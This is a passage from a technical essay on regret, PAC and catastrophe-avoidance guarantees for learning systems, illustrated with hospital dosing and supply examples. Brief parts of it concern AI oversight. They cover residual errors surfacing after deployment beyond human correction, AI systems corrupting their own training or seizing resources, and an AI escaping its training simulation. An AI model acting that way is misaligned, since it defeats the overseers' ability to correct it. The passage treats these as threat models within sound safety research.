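| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,517 |
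| 2,302,585 | 2,303 | 2,303 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,799 |

The per-instance bound allows fewer failures than Hedge's bound up to about 2.3 million decisions and more after that, because T/1,000 grows faster than √T. But even at 10 million decisions, only the per-instance bound limits the risk to each patient, because the 4,799 failures Hedge's bound allows could all affect patients with the same rare condition.

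If the comparator's failure rate is 0.1% or more, the totals never cross. For example, if the best rule fails for 1% of patients, Hedge's bound allows 100 + 152 = 252 unsafe doses among the first 10,000, and the fraction of unsafe doses it allows never falls below 1%.

The crossing point also depends on what the hospital knows. If it knew that one rule was perfect, it could discard each rule at its first unsafe recommendation and pick at random from the others. The expected number of unsafe doses would then be at most ln 100, or about 4.6, over a run of any length. The limit of 0.001 allows 4.6 unsafe doses after about 4,600 patients. Hedge's bound is much higher because it also covers the case where every rule is sometimes wrong.

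### Counting large mistakes

In the earlier table of ten doses, one large error and ten small ones had the same regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, criticize regret bounds for this weakness and compare them with *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which count only mistakes above a chosen size.

In episodic learning, the learner follows a policy in each episode, such as one patient's course of treatment. The *shortfall* is how far that policy's expected reward falls below the best possible policy's. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε never exceeds a finite limit, however long the run. If the reward is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, ε is 0.1 and the limit is 500, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at most 500 patients receive a treatment whose cure rate is more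 than 10 percentage points below the best.

Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every two-armed bandit problem. To see why, suppose treatment A cures 60% of patients and treatment B cures 50%. If ε is below 0.1, a PAC learner has to stop using B in most runs, say after at most 20 patients.

Now suppose B really cures 70%. Its first 20 patients could still do badly enough for the learner to give up on it. Any particular series of 20 results is at least 0.6²⁰ times as likely with a cure rate of 70% as with one of 50%, so the chance of this mistake is at least roughly one in 27,000. Every later patient's chance of a cure would then be 10 percentage points lower. On average, this loses at least three or four cures per million patients. That loss is very small, but it grows in proportion to T, and the learner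 can prevent that only by continuing to try B forever. But if B is the worse treatment, every such trial is a mistake, so the number of mistakes grows without limit.

This conflict matters mainly for runs with no fixed end. A hospital that knows its horizon T can set δ to 1/T, so the runs in which the PAC bound fails add at most one lost cure to the expected regret.

A learner with small regret can still make the worst possible mistake infinitely often. Suppose it gives the worst treatment to patients number 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the best treatment to everyone else. It makes four mistakes in the first 10,000 cases and six in the first million, so its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases, T.

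Some real algorithms do keep returning to bad options, though not on such a schedule. Dann and colleagues explain that algorithms such as UCRL2 add a margin for uncertainty to each option's estimated value, then choose the option with the highest total. The margin is roughly √(ln T / n), where T is the number of decisions so far and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option. For a treatment tried 100 times, the margin rises from 0.30 after 10,000 patients to 0.43 after 100 million if the algorithm doesn't use the treatment in between. Eventually the margin is large enough for the algorithm to try the treatment again.

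PAC bounds have the opposite weakness, because they ignore every mistake smaller than ε. An algorithm that is always 5 percentage points below the best cure rate satisfies a bound for ε = 0.1, yet it loses 500 cures over 10,000 patients. Many PAC algorithms stop learning once they find a policy within ε of the best, so they may never correct such a shortfall.

### A limit for every size of mistake

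Dann and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, *Uniform-PAC*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε must stay within a limit for *every* ε at once. The limit may rise as ε gets smaller. For example, if it were 5/ε², it would allow the following numbers of patients over a run of any length:

| Cure rate below the best by more than | Most patients affected |
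|---|---|
| 50 points | 20 |
| 10 points | 500 |
| 5 points | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 50,000 |

With probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm that meets this requirement eventually stops making mistakes larger than any given size, so its shortfall goes to zero. The requirement also implies a high-probability regret bound, since the total shortfall equals the number of shortfalls above ε, added up over all values of ε. In the example, the total is at most 2√(5T), or about 447 lost cures over 10,000 patients.

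Their algorithm, UBEV, achieves this with a margin of about √(ln ln n / n), plus terms that don't depend on the length of the run. Since the margin doesn't grow while a treatment goes unused, UBEV can permanently stop using a bad treatment. In simulations, it learned considerably faster than a similar algorithm that used the older kind of margin.

The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For a problem with 50 possible patient states, 3 treatments and 10 steps per episode, the theorem allows 75 million episodes with a shortfall above a tenth of the maximum reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. Uniform-PAC also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. In the table, the 20 patients with a shortfall above 50 points could be the first 20 or could come years apart. Since every Uniform-PAC algorithm is also PAC, its expected regret can't be sublinear on every two-armed problem. In runs where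 the guarantee fails, the algorithm may permanently stop using the best treatment.

Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats Uniform-PAC as the bridge between PAC and regret. It reports that others have extended the guarantee from small problems to ones where rewards depend linearly on known features of a case. For more flexible models, the main open problem is to find conditions that can be checked from data. Current results assume *Bellman completeness*, roughly, that the learner's class of models can also represent the result of looking one step further ahead. Steier says this can rarely be checked in practice, and warns that applying the linear results to arbitrary features from a neural network can create misleading confidence.

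Steier also describes *policy certificates*, which bound each episode's shortfall as it happens, and recommends using a policy only when this bound is low enough. For a hospital, such a certificate is closer to a per-instance bound than regret is, though it bounds an average outcome rather than the chance of an unsafe dose.

### Choosing one rule to keep

Steier defines PAC differently from Dann and colleagues. In Steier's definition, the algorithm runs for a set number of episodes and then, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a policy within ε of the best. The definition doesn't limit how badly the algorithm performs during those episodes. Steier motivates it with a clinical trial in which thousands of harmful treatments would be unacceptable, but an algorithm could give that many and still satisfy the definition.

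Dann and colleagues prove that a regret bound can't give a finite limit on the number of mistakes, whereas Steier writes that tight enough regret results can be turned into PAC guarantees. They can both be right, because low regret over a run can help to find one good policy at the end of it, even without a finite limit on the number of mistakes.

The standard method is *online-to-batch conversion*. It assumes that the patients are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The hospital runs Hedge on 10,000 patients and saves the weights as they stood before each one. It then picks one of these 10,000 versions at random and uses it, without further learning, for new patients. Each version set its dose before it had learned anything from that patient, so the patient was a fair test of it. The average failure probability of the versions is therefore Hedge's expected total loss divided by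 T, which gives

failure probability on a new patient ≤ failure probability of the best rule + regret bound / T.

Here, the last term is 152/10,000, or about 1.5 percentage points. To reduce it to 0.1 points, the hospital would need about 2.3 million patients, the same number at which the two totals crossed. If the loss is the distance in milligrams from the best dose, the hospital can instead average the doses that all the versions recommend. The average dose is never farther from the best dose than the recommended doses are on average.

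The result limits only the average error, so it has the same weakness as marginal coverage. It also applies only if new patients come from the same distribution as the old ones. Hedge's regret bound doesn't need that assumption, but it covers only the patients in the run.

Keeping regret low during learning isn't the best way to find a good final choice. *Pure Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits Problems* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2009) distinguishes cumulative regret from *simple regret*, the expected shortfall of the single option that the learner recommends at the end. One of its examples is a mobile phone that tests several channels before a call, where only the quality of the channel used for the call matters.

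With three or more options, the lower a method's cumulative regret, the higher the smallest final-choice regret it can provably guarantee, where final-choice regret is the gap in expected reward between the best option and the one chosen at the end. If cumulative regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, T, final-choice regret can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than some power of T. Testing all options equally often makes it shrink exponentially in T.

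Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and two others each cure 50%. A hospital can split 10,000 patients equally among the three treatments, or it can use a learner whose cumulative regret is close to the lowest possible, which would give each weaker treatment to only about 450 patients. The table shows rough estimates.

| | Equal testing | Low cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cures lost during the test | 667 | 90 |
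| Chance of recommending a weaker treatment | Less than one in 10¹⁵ | About one in 30,000 |

The learner with low regret protects patients during the test but gathers less evidence about the weaker treatments. Which matters more depends on how many people will later receive the recommended treatment. For 10,000 later patients, a 1-in-30,000 chance of losing 1,000 cures is clearly less harmful than losing 577 more cures during the test.

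### Errors left over from training

A regret bound can allow more errors than a system made in training. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who raised the hard case against Cohen's imitator, and Wei Dai discussed whether the remaining errors could happen after deployment, in the comments on Zhu (2018), *Paul's research agenda FAQ*.

Christiano planned to have many copies of an AI model work together on a hard task, then train the model on the smaller tasks that came up along the way. One such hard task would be searching for inputs that make another model behave malignly. Since the tasks would change over time, Christiano wanted a regret bound rather than a guarantee for one fixed distribution.

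Dai asked whether a good regret bound would make a system immune to distribution shift. Christiano replied that it would not, because the system could still perform arbitrarily badly after deployment until someone corrected it with new data. Dai then considered the bound 2√(d ln(d) T), where d is the number of options and T is the number of steps. If the system's regret had already reached this bound during training, it could then grow only as fast as the bound, about 1/√T per step for small d, however the distribution changed.

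Christiano agreed with the mathematics but called using up the allowed regret in training "extremely infeasible". Developers would need to know the exact regret bound and find every mistake the model could make.

In the hospital's case, Hedge's regret limit is 152 after 10,000 patients and 215 after 20,000. If the regret is 152 after the first 10,000, the next 10,000 can add at most 63. But if it is only 20, the next 10,000 can add up to 195, and the first 132 of those patients could all receive unsafe doses. These figures assume that the limit holds at every point in the run. A better training record therefore leaves room for more errors later, though it doesn't make them more likely.

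Dai made the same objection using the example of a model whose regret is 1,000 below the limit. The model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound, so repeating a test a few times would prove nothing. Christiano conceded this but replied that the developers could run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of training.

That answer works for the task Christiano had in mind. If the model repeatedly searches for an input that causes bad behaviour, most of the searches can fail as long as one succeeds, and a failed search only uses some computing time. The answer doesn't work for setting doses, because a correct dose for the 1,001st patient doesn't help the first 1,000.

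Dai also worried that the "missing" regret might occur at any time after deployment. The system would then need more human feedback, and humans might be too slow to provide it. Developers would have to choose between falling behind their competitors and continuing without enough oversight. Christiano answered "Yes" and added that every machine learning system has this problem, although an unaligned system could get its new training data directly from the world.

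Christiano still thought that if the overall method worked at all, there was a more than 50% chance of reducing the human role to small questions or removing it altogether. The model might then keep working on unfamiliar tasks without much new human feedback. If that failed, Christiano wrote, it was unclear whether any formal guarantee was possible. Developers could still train on a wider range of situations that seemed likely to come up.

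## When one mistake cannot be undone

Christiano expected people to correct a system's errors after deployment by giving it new data. This works only if they can repair the damage. Sublinear regret doesn't protect against a *catastrophe*, which is harm that no later decision can repair, such as a fatal dose.

Suppose each of 10,000 decisions carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, while the comparator carries no risk. If the loss is the chance of catastrophe, the regret is 100, which is the square root of 10,000 and well within Hedge's limit of 152. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 10,000 decisions is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

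The table shows the chance of avoiding catastrophe for three levels of total risk, spread evenly over T decisions.

| Total risk | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √T | 0.003% | 2 in 10⁴⁴ | 3 in 10⁴³⁵ |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1/√T | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the average risk per decision falls from 10% to 0.1% as the run gets longer, but catastrophe becomes more certain. The chance of surviving a run is the product of the chances of surviving each decision. For small risks, this product is close to e^(−total risk), so survival becomes nearly certain only if the total risk goes to zero. *Subconstant regret* is total regret that goes to zero as T grows.

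A run of a million decisions can carry less total risk than a run of 10,000, because a procedure given the number of decisions, T, in advance can take less risk from the first decision if the run will be long. Within a single run, the total never falls, since each decision can only add risk.

### Traps

Trial and error can't guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, when a mistake can't be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 each time. The other leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does next. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so every algorithm has regret proportional to T in at least one of them.

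Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes. Some assume that the environment resets after each episode. Others measure regret in each episode from wherever the earlier episodes left the agent, so an agent already in a trap adds no further regret. Kosoy points out that many algorithms with such guarantees explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. That would be unacceptable for a spaceship or a surgical robot, unless a simulation could capture everything that matters about the real world.

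### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a *mentor*, a trusted party who can show it what to do. In each case, the agent either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor and takes the mentor's action. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case, given that none has happened so far. Because each payoff is conditional in this way, their product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, even if the risks are related.

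The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is

ln(mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − ln(agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe),

with both chances calculated for the same sequence of cases. If the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is 99% of the mentor's. The goal is for this regret to go to zero as T grows, while the share of cases in which the agent asks also goes to zero.

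To stop asking, the agent has to apply old answers to new cases. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*: an action that the mentor chose in one case is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar case. Let m(x) be the mentor's action in case x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. For any two cases x and x′, the assumption is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

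where L is a constant. For example, if a doctor ignores a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe too.

### Too many bands to ask about

In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor too rarely will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of cases in which an algorithm asks goes to zero, its worst-case regret has no upper limit. This is true even if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the agent knows L and all the cases in advance.

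Their proof uses cases described by a single number between 0 and 1. For the hospital, this could be a measure of kidney function. They divide the range into many narrow bands and allow two actions, say a low dose and a high one. In each band, one dose is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The danger is greatest in the middle of the band and falls to zero at its edges. Since both doses are safe at every edge, the safe dose can switch from one band to the next without violating local generalization. Knowing the right dose in one band therefore doesn't help identify the right dose in any other.

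Suppose L is 1, and the hospital has 100 million patients, a million bands and a budget of 10,000 questions. The questions can cover at most 1% of the bands. The software has to guess in the rest, so it gives about 49.5 million patients the wrong dose. Each mistake carries an average risk of catastrophe of one in four million, and these risks add up to about 12.4. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about four in a million, whereas the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

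There must be more bands than the hospital can ask about, but few enough that mistakes remain dangerous. With 10,000 bands, the hospital could ask about all of them. With 100 million, each mistake would be so harmless that giving every patient the wrong dose would still leave at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof works because, whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the number of bands can be chosen to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

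### Making mistakes both rare and small

An agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues use two standard measures of simplicity. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on even the best learner when some policy in the class is always right. If it is finite, their guarantee holds for any sequence of cases. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. If only the VC dimension is finite, they also need the restriction described earlier, which prevents the adversary from concentrating on a small set of cases.

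For example, suppose the mentor gives the low dose to every patient below some cutoff in kidney function and the high dose to everyone else. The class of all such rules has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing patients close to the cutoff. The class of rules in the impossibility proof has a VC dimension equal to the number of bands, which grows without limit.

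The algorithm combines Hedge with a check for unfamiliar cases:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class.
2. In a small random share of cases, ask the mentor and update Hedge's weights.
3. In every other case, let Hedge propose an action.
4. Look for a similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that same action. If there is one, take the action. Otherwise, ask the mentor and save the answer.

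The check limits the harm from the few mistakes Hedge makes. If Hedge selects the wrong dose but the mentor gave that dose to a similar patient, local generalization limits the added risk to L times the distance between the two patients.

The table shows how this works when a single number describes each case and L is 1. It ignores logarithms and other constants.

| | Formula | T = 1 million | T = 1 trillion |
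|---|---|---|---|
| Largest distance that counts as similar | T^(−2/3) | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 |
| Mistakes | T^(1/3) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total added risk | T^(−1/3) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Questions | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Share of cases with a question | T^(−1/6) | 10% | 1% |

The number of mistakes grows, but the harm from each one shrinks faster, so the total added risk goes to zero. The figures for a million patients are optimistic because the regret bound contains a factor of ln T, which alone would raise the 1% to about 14%.

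### If the mentor is unsafe

Regret here is measured against the mentor, who may not be safe. Suppose the mentor is a pharmacist who makes a fatal error in one dose per million. The chance of no fatal error is 99% over 10,000 doses, 37% over a million and 0.005% over 10 million. Software with a regret of 0.01 would have almost the same chances, so over 10 million doses it would almost certainly kill someone.

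Plaut and colleagues recommend using a mentor who is almost always safe, and perhaps avoiding the application if no such mentor exists. They add that the bound is still informative for a mentor who will eventually cause a catastrophe, because it limits how much sooner the agent becomes unsafe than the mentor does.

### Why similarity matters

Without an assumption like local generalization, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general if the agent rarely asks the mentor, even when the VC dimension is finite and the adversary can't concentrate on a few cases.

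Suppose a drug is safe for everyone except patients in one very narrow range of kidney function, for whom it is always fatal. The range could be anywhere, and a few of the hospital's patients fall within it. If the software asks about 1% of patients, there is only about a 1% chance that it asks about the first patient in the range. The possible policies are simple, but that doesn't help the software find the range. Assuming local generalization rules this example out, because the risk then can't jump from zero to certainty between two nearly identical patients.

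Whether the assumption holds depends on how the system represents a case. If the risk of cancer jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm, then size in millimetres is a poor measure of similarity, and a better one would place 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent must calculate the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case without error, though it doesn't need to know L or have a full description of such a measure. Calculating that distance without error amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody knows how to build.

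### High reward without a way back

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, like a car that never leaves the garage. Plaut and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions affect what happens next and the environment never resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under similar assumptions.

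Regret here compares a mentor and an agent that start in the same state and then follow separate paths. It is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor avoids a trap that the agent falls into on the first step, the regret includes everything the agent loses over the rest of the run.

The main step in their proof is a surprisingly simple inequality. If an algorithm's total added risk of catastrophe is at most R in every environment that meets the assumptions, then

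regret in reward ≤ (T + 1) × R.

The same algorithm works for both problems because it never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way however we define a catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore holds for every choice of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. In particular, we can choose payoffs that represent the chance of reaching the good states the mentor would reach. The agent's chance of being in such states is then at most R below the mentor's at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, being in worse states reduces reward by at most R per step, or TR in total. Choosing worse actions in those states reduces the total by at most another R.

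Subconstant risk of catastrophe therefore implies sublinear regret in reward. In one dimension, again ignoring constants and logarithms, R is T^(−1/4), and the number of questions and the regret are both T^(3/4). Over 100 million steps, the agent would ask about a million questions and lose about 1% of the possible reward. These settings require fewer questions than those in the first paper, but the risk of catastrophe falls more slowly. Over a trillion steps, the agent would ask a billion questions instead of 10 billion, but the added risk would be 0.1% instead of 0.01%.

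The result requires that, in any state, copying what the mentor would do in a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's own choice. The agent must also observe the full state, measure distances between states perfectly and know a learnable class that contains the mentor's policy. It doesn't need to know anything else about the environment, and the number of possible states can be infinite.

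Having many features is a serious practical problem, because the agent needs examples from all over the feature space. With n features, the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten features, this is about 530,000 questions in the first million steps. The limit on added risk would be about 0.53, which is too weak to be useful to a hospital. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest starting with existing data so that the agent doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

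### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may not be available, especially if there are many AI systems to supervise. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent without a mentor. In each case, the agent either abstains, which means doing nothing for a reward of 0, or *commits* to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns a reward of at most 1, but the agent can lose any amount.

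The earlier policy works well in familiar cases. The agent measures how unfamiliar a case is by its distance from a typical one, and the reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance. The agent learns nothing when it abstains, so it can learn about the policy's rewards only by taking a risk.

Liaw and Plaut first show that an agent must take unfamiliarity into account. Suppose half of all cases are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, an agent that commits in the first case whatever its distance has an infinite expected loss from that decision alone. Waiting a few rounds before the first attempt doesn't help. Many standard bandit algorithms fail here because they begin by trying every action once.

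The second negative result shows that caution isn't always enough. Suppose all 10,000 cases in a run are at distance 10,000, and the policy might either earn 1 every time or lose 9,999 every time. If the agent ever commits, it could lose 9,999 on that one decision, but if it never does, it could miss out on a total reward of 10,000. Whatever the agent does, its regret is therefore proportional to T in at least one of the two situations.

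Between these extremes, a cautious algorithm can achieve sublinear regret if the cases are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It abstains when the distance exceeds about ln T. It divides the remaining region into small cells and commits in each one until the evidence shows that committing there does more harm than good. For T = 10,000 in one dimension, this region extends about 9.2 in each direction and contains about 400 cells.

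Ignoring constants, the regret in one dimension is at most

T^(2/3) × (ln T)² + T × (probability that the distance is at least ln T).

The first term is the regret from learning within the region, and the second is the regret from abstaining outside it. The first term is larger than T until T reaches about 24 million decisions, so for shorter runs the formula is no better than assuming a regret of one per decision. The second term can also grow almost as fast as T. If the probability of exceeding a distance r is 1/r, the agent still abstains in about 7% of cases when T is a million.

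This algorithm limits how bad a mistake can be, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. It deliberately tries the policy in cells where the policy may do harm. If L is 1, the largest loss it risks is about 9 when T is 10,000 and about 21 when T is a billion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is catastrophic for every T, since a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. The model therefore suits large financial losses better than deaths, because later good doses can't make up for a fatal one.

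### An advisor who never enters a trap

Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than the advisor who helps it. The agent can *delegate* a decision to the advisor and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that reduces the best reward achievable in the long run, and that in every state the advisor has more than some minimum chance ε of taking a best action. An advisor who takes a best action only 2% of the time in each state would qualify for ε = 1%, as long as the other actions are safe.

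The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe under all of them because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor.

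Delegating also helps the agent learn which hypotheses are wrong. Suppose one hypothesis implies that the advisor takes a certain action more than 1% of the time, and another implies that the advisor never takes it. If the advisor takes it once, the second hypothesis must be false. If the advisor has 300 opportunities to take it and never does, the first becomes much less likely, since the chance of that under the first hypothesis is less than 5%.

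The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff. If the cutoff is low enough, the agent is unlikely to discard the true hypothesis, by the same argument that Bengio and colleagues use for their harm bound.

Kosoy discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, so the planning horizon is roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. As H grows, the fraction of the possible reward that the agent loses shrinks as H^(−1/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). Unlike the guarantees from Plaut and colleagues, this one compares the agent with the best possible policy, not just with the helper.

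The constants are large, however. With N hypotheses, the limit on lost reward contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for only 100 hypotheses. If we ignore the other factors, H would have to be about 10¹⁶ steps to bring the limit down to 10%. The guarantee applies only if the true hypothesis is on the list.

### Practising before deployment

Another option is to let the system fail where failures do no harm. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, divides learning into two phases. In the first phase, the learner can choose dangerous actions because they take place in a simulation or human overseers only evaluate them. It then picks one policy to use in the real world.

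Dangerous cases may be very rare, and so hard to find. If one patient in a million has a combination of conditions that makes a policy fatal, the hospital would need to simulate about 3 million ordinary patients to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem. The post's solution is to draw cases from a guess about where catastrophes are likely. The guess needs only what the post calls a grain of truth, which means that it gives each case at least 1/a of its probability among catastrophes, for some known number a. If a is 100, each simulated patient has at least a 1% chance of having the dangerous combination, so about 300 patients are enough.

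The learning time then depends on a rather than on how rare catastrophes are. The post's bound grows with the square of a, but a coauthor commented that this was almost certainly unnecessary. The assumptions are harder to fix. The guess needs a grain of truth for every policy the learner might choose, and at least one available policy must carry no risk of catastrophe. According to the post, the method also fails if an AI system can escape from its simulation, because mistakes during practice would no longer be harmless.

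### What each method needs from its helper

The table compares the four kinds of help.

| Work | Helper | What the helper must do | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues, and the 2025 sequel | A mentor during use | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Similar cases carry similar risks |
| Kosoy | An advisor during use | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a best action | The truth is on a finite list of hypotheses |
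| Liaw and Plaut | None | – | Abstaining is always safe |
| *Online Learning 2* | A simulator or overseers before use | Reveal catastrophes without causing them | The guess about dangerous cases has a grain of truth |

If the hospital's pharmacist makes one fatal error per million doses, Kosoy's assumption fails, because it allows no chance of entering a trap. The guarantee from Plaut and colleagues still holds, but it compares the software with a pharmacist who sometimes kills patients. Kosoy's method is a better fit if the pharmacist is always safe but rarely chooses the best treatment, because the software can learn to choose better treatments. Under Plaut and colleagues' guarantee, it might only learn to do as well as the pharmacist.

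If abstaining can cause harm, it has the same problem as an unsafe mentor. Withholding an unfamiliar dose may be safe for a patient with a mild headache, but a diabetic who needs insulin could die without it. The hospital can't treat doing nothing as a safe default for that patient, so the software needs someone to ask.

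## When small regret is enough for safety

If a small number of decisions can't do much harm, a limit on total regret may be the only safety guarantee a system needs. Paul Christiano argued this in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), a post about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition excludes AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. It also excludes setting doses, because a single dose can be fatal.

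Suppose the hospital also uses software to order supplies. A bad order wastes at most $10, and staff notice the waste when they compare the order with what the wards used. The hospital can then retrain the software, so a few bad orders hardly matter.

### Christiano's target

The formal definition uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ (rho) is the largest difference in utility that a single output can make.
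- k is the delay before correction. The hospital can train the software on everything up to decision t before the software makes decision t + k.

The target is a total utility no more than about ρk√T below that of an aligned model, ignoring constants.

The utility of an output includes its future effects, assuming an aligned model makes every later decision. If one order commits the hospital to a bad ten-year contract, ρ includes all the losses that later good decisions can't avoid.

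The table shows the target for a million decisions in three cases.

| Software's task | ρ | k | ρk√T | Most the hospital could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders, checked daily | $10 | 100 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Routine orders, checked yearly | $10 | 50,000 | $500 million | $10 million |
| Contracts that could bankrupt the hospital | $1 billion | 100 | $100 trillion | $1 billion |

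With daily checks, the bound rules out losing more than a tenth of the money at risk. In the other two cases it rules out nothing, because it is larger than the largest possible loss. A longer run would eventually help with the yearly checks, since the money at risk grows with T and the bound only with √T. But the bound would not fall below the money at risk until the software had made 2.5 billion orders, which would take 50,000 years at 50,000 orders a year.

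### Adding up single decisions

Christiano starts by splitting the total loss into one loss per decision. Suppose the hospital has three orders left to make, and the software gradually takes over from an aligned model.

| Who makes the orders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The aligned model makes all three | $100 |
| The software makes the first | $98 |
| The software makes the first two | $98 |
| The software makes all three | $93 |

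The software's orders cost $2, $0 and $5, which add up to the total loss of $7. This works for any number of decisions, because each row starts from the value where the previous one ended and everything in between cancels. In general,

regret = sum of [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)],

where yₜ is the software's output at step t, y*ₜ is what the aligned model would do in the same situation, and Uₜ is the utility of an output as defined above. Ordinary regret ignores the harm a decision does by making later cases worse. Here, that harm counts against the decision that caused it.

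No single difference is larger than ρ, so this is now an ordinary online learning problem. After each decision, the developer can adjust the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, a method called *stochastic gradient descent*. This method keeps the sum to about ρ√T if the losses are convex, the aligned model is fixed, and k is 1. Christiano expects longer delays to work similarly.

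The regret bound holds for any sequence of inputs, including one in which the kind of input changes partway through. The system may do badly for a while after the change, but retraining on the new cases corrects it, and in a low-stakes setting the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm.

### Neural networks that stop adapting

A loss is *convex* if its graph is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill from any point leads towards the lowest one. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, and Christiano acknowledges that such a bound is hard to prove for one. He replies that poor optimisation would hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the sensible comparator is the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one.

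A commenter objected that the best model training can find may still be worse than whatever people would use instead, such as human staff.

Christiano also promised to reconsider if experiments showed that online bounds fail for neural networks. Some recent evidence points that way. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it improved. Models of every size they tried, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese.

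Larger models kept their ability to learn for longer. According to the formula Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted, ten times as many parameters delay the decline by a factor of about 6.7, and a billion-parameter model would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was fairly small. A regret bound could still hold, with a larger constant, if learning were slightly slower, but not if it kept getting slower.

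One possible explanation comes from *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025), which describes regions of a network's parameter space that gradient descent can enter but not leave. A convex loss has no such regions.

How suddenly conditions change also matters. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks kept much more of their ability to learn when one task blended gradually into the next. But gradual change may not fully solve the problem, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw this ability decline even in models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages. Developers could start again with a new network, but training it would take longer, which increases k.

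The aligned model may also have to change. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) proves an optimal regret bound of about √(T(1 + P)) for convex losses over T decisions, where P is the total distance moved by the comparator, here the aligned model. With a million decisions, the bound is 1,000 for a fixed comparator and 10,000 for one that moves a total distance of 99. If the comparator moves by 0.01 at every step, the bound is about 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, and a longer run doesn't reduce this average. Christiano thinks comparing the system with a single aligned model, the most capable one at the end of training, would be enough.

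### Feedback that comes late or never

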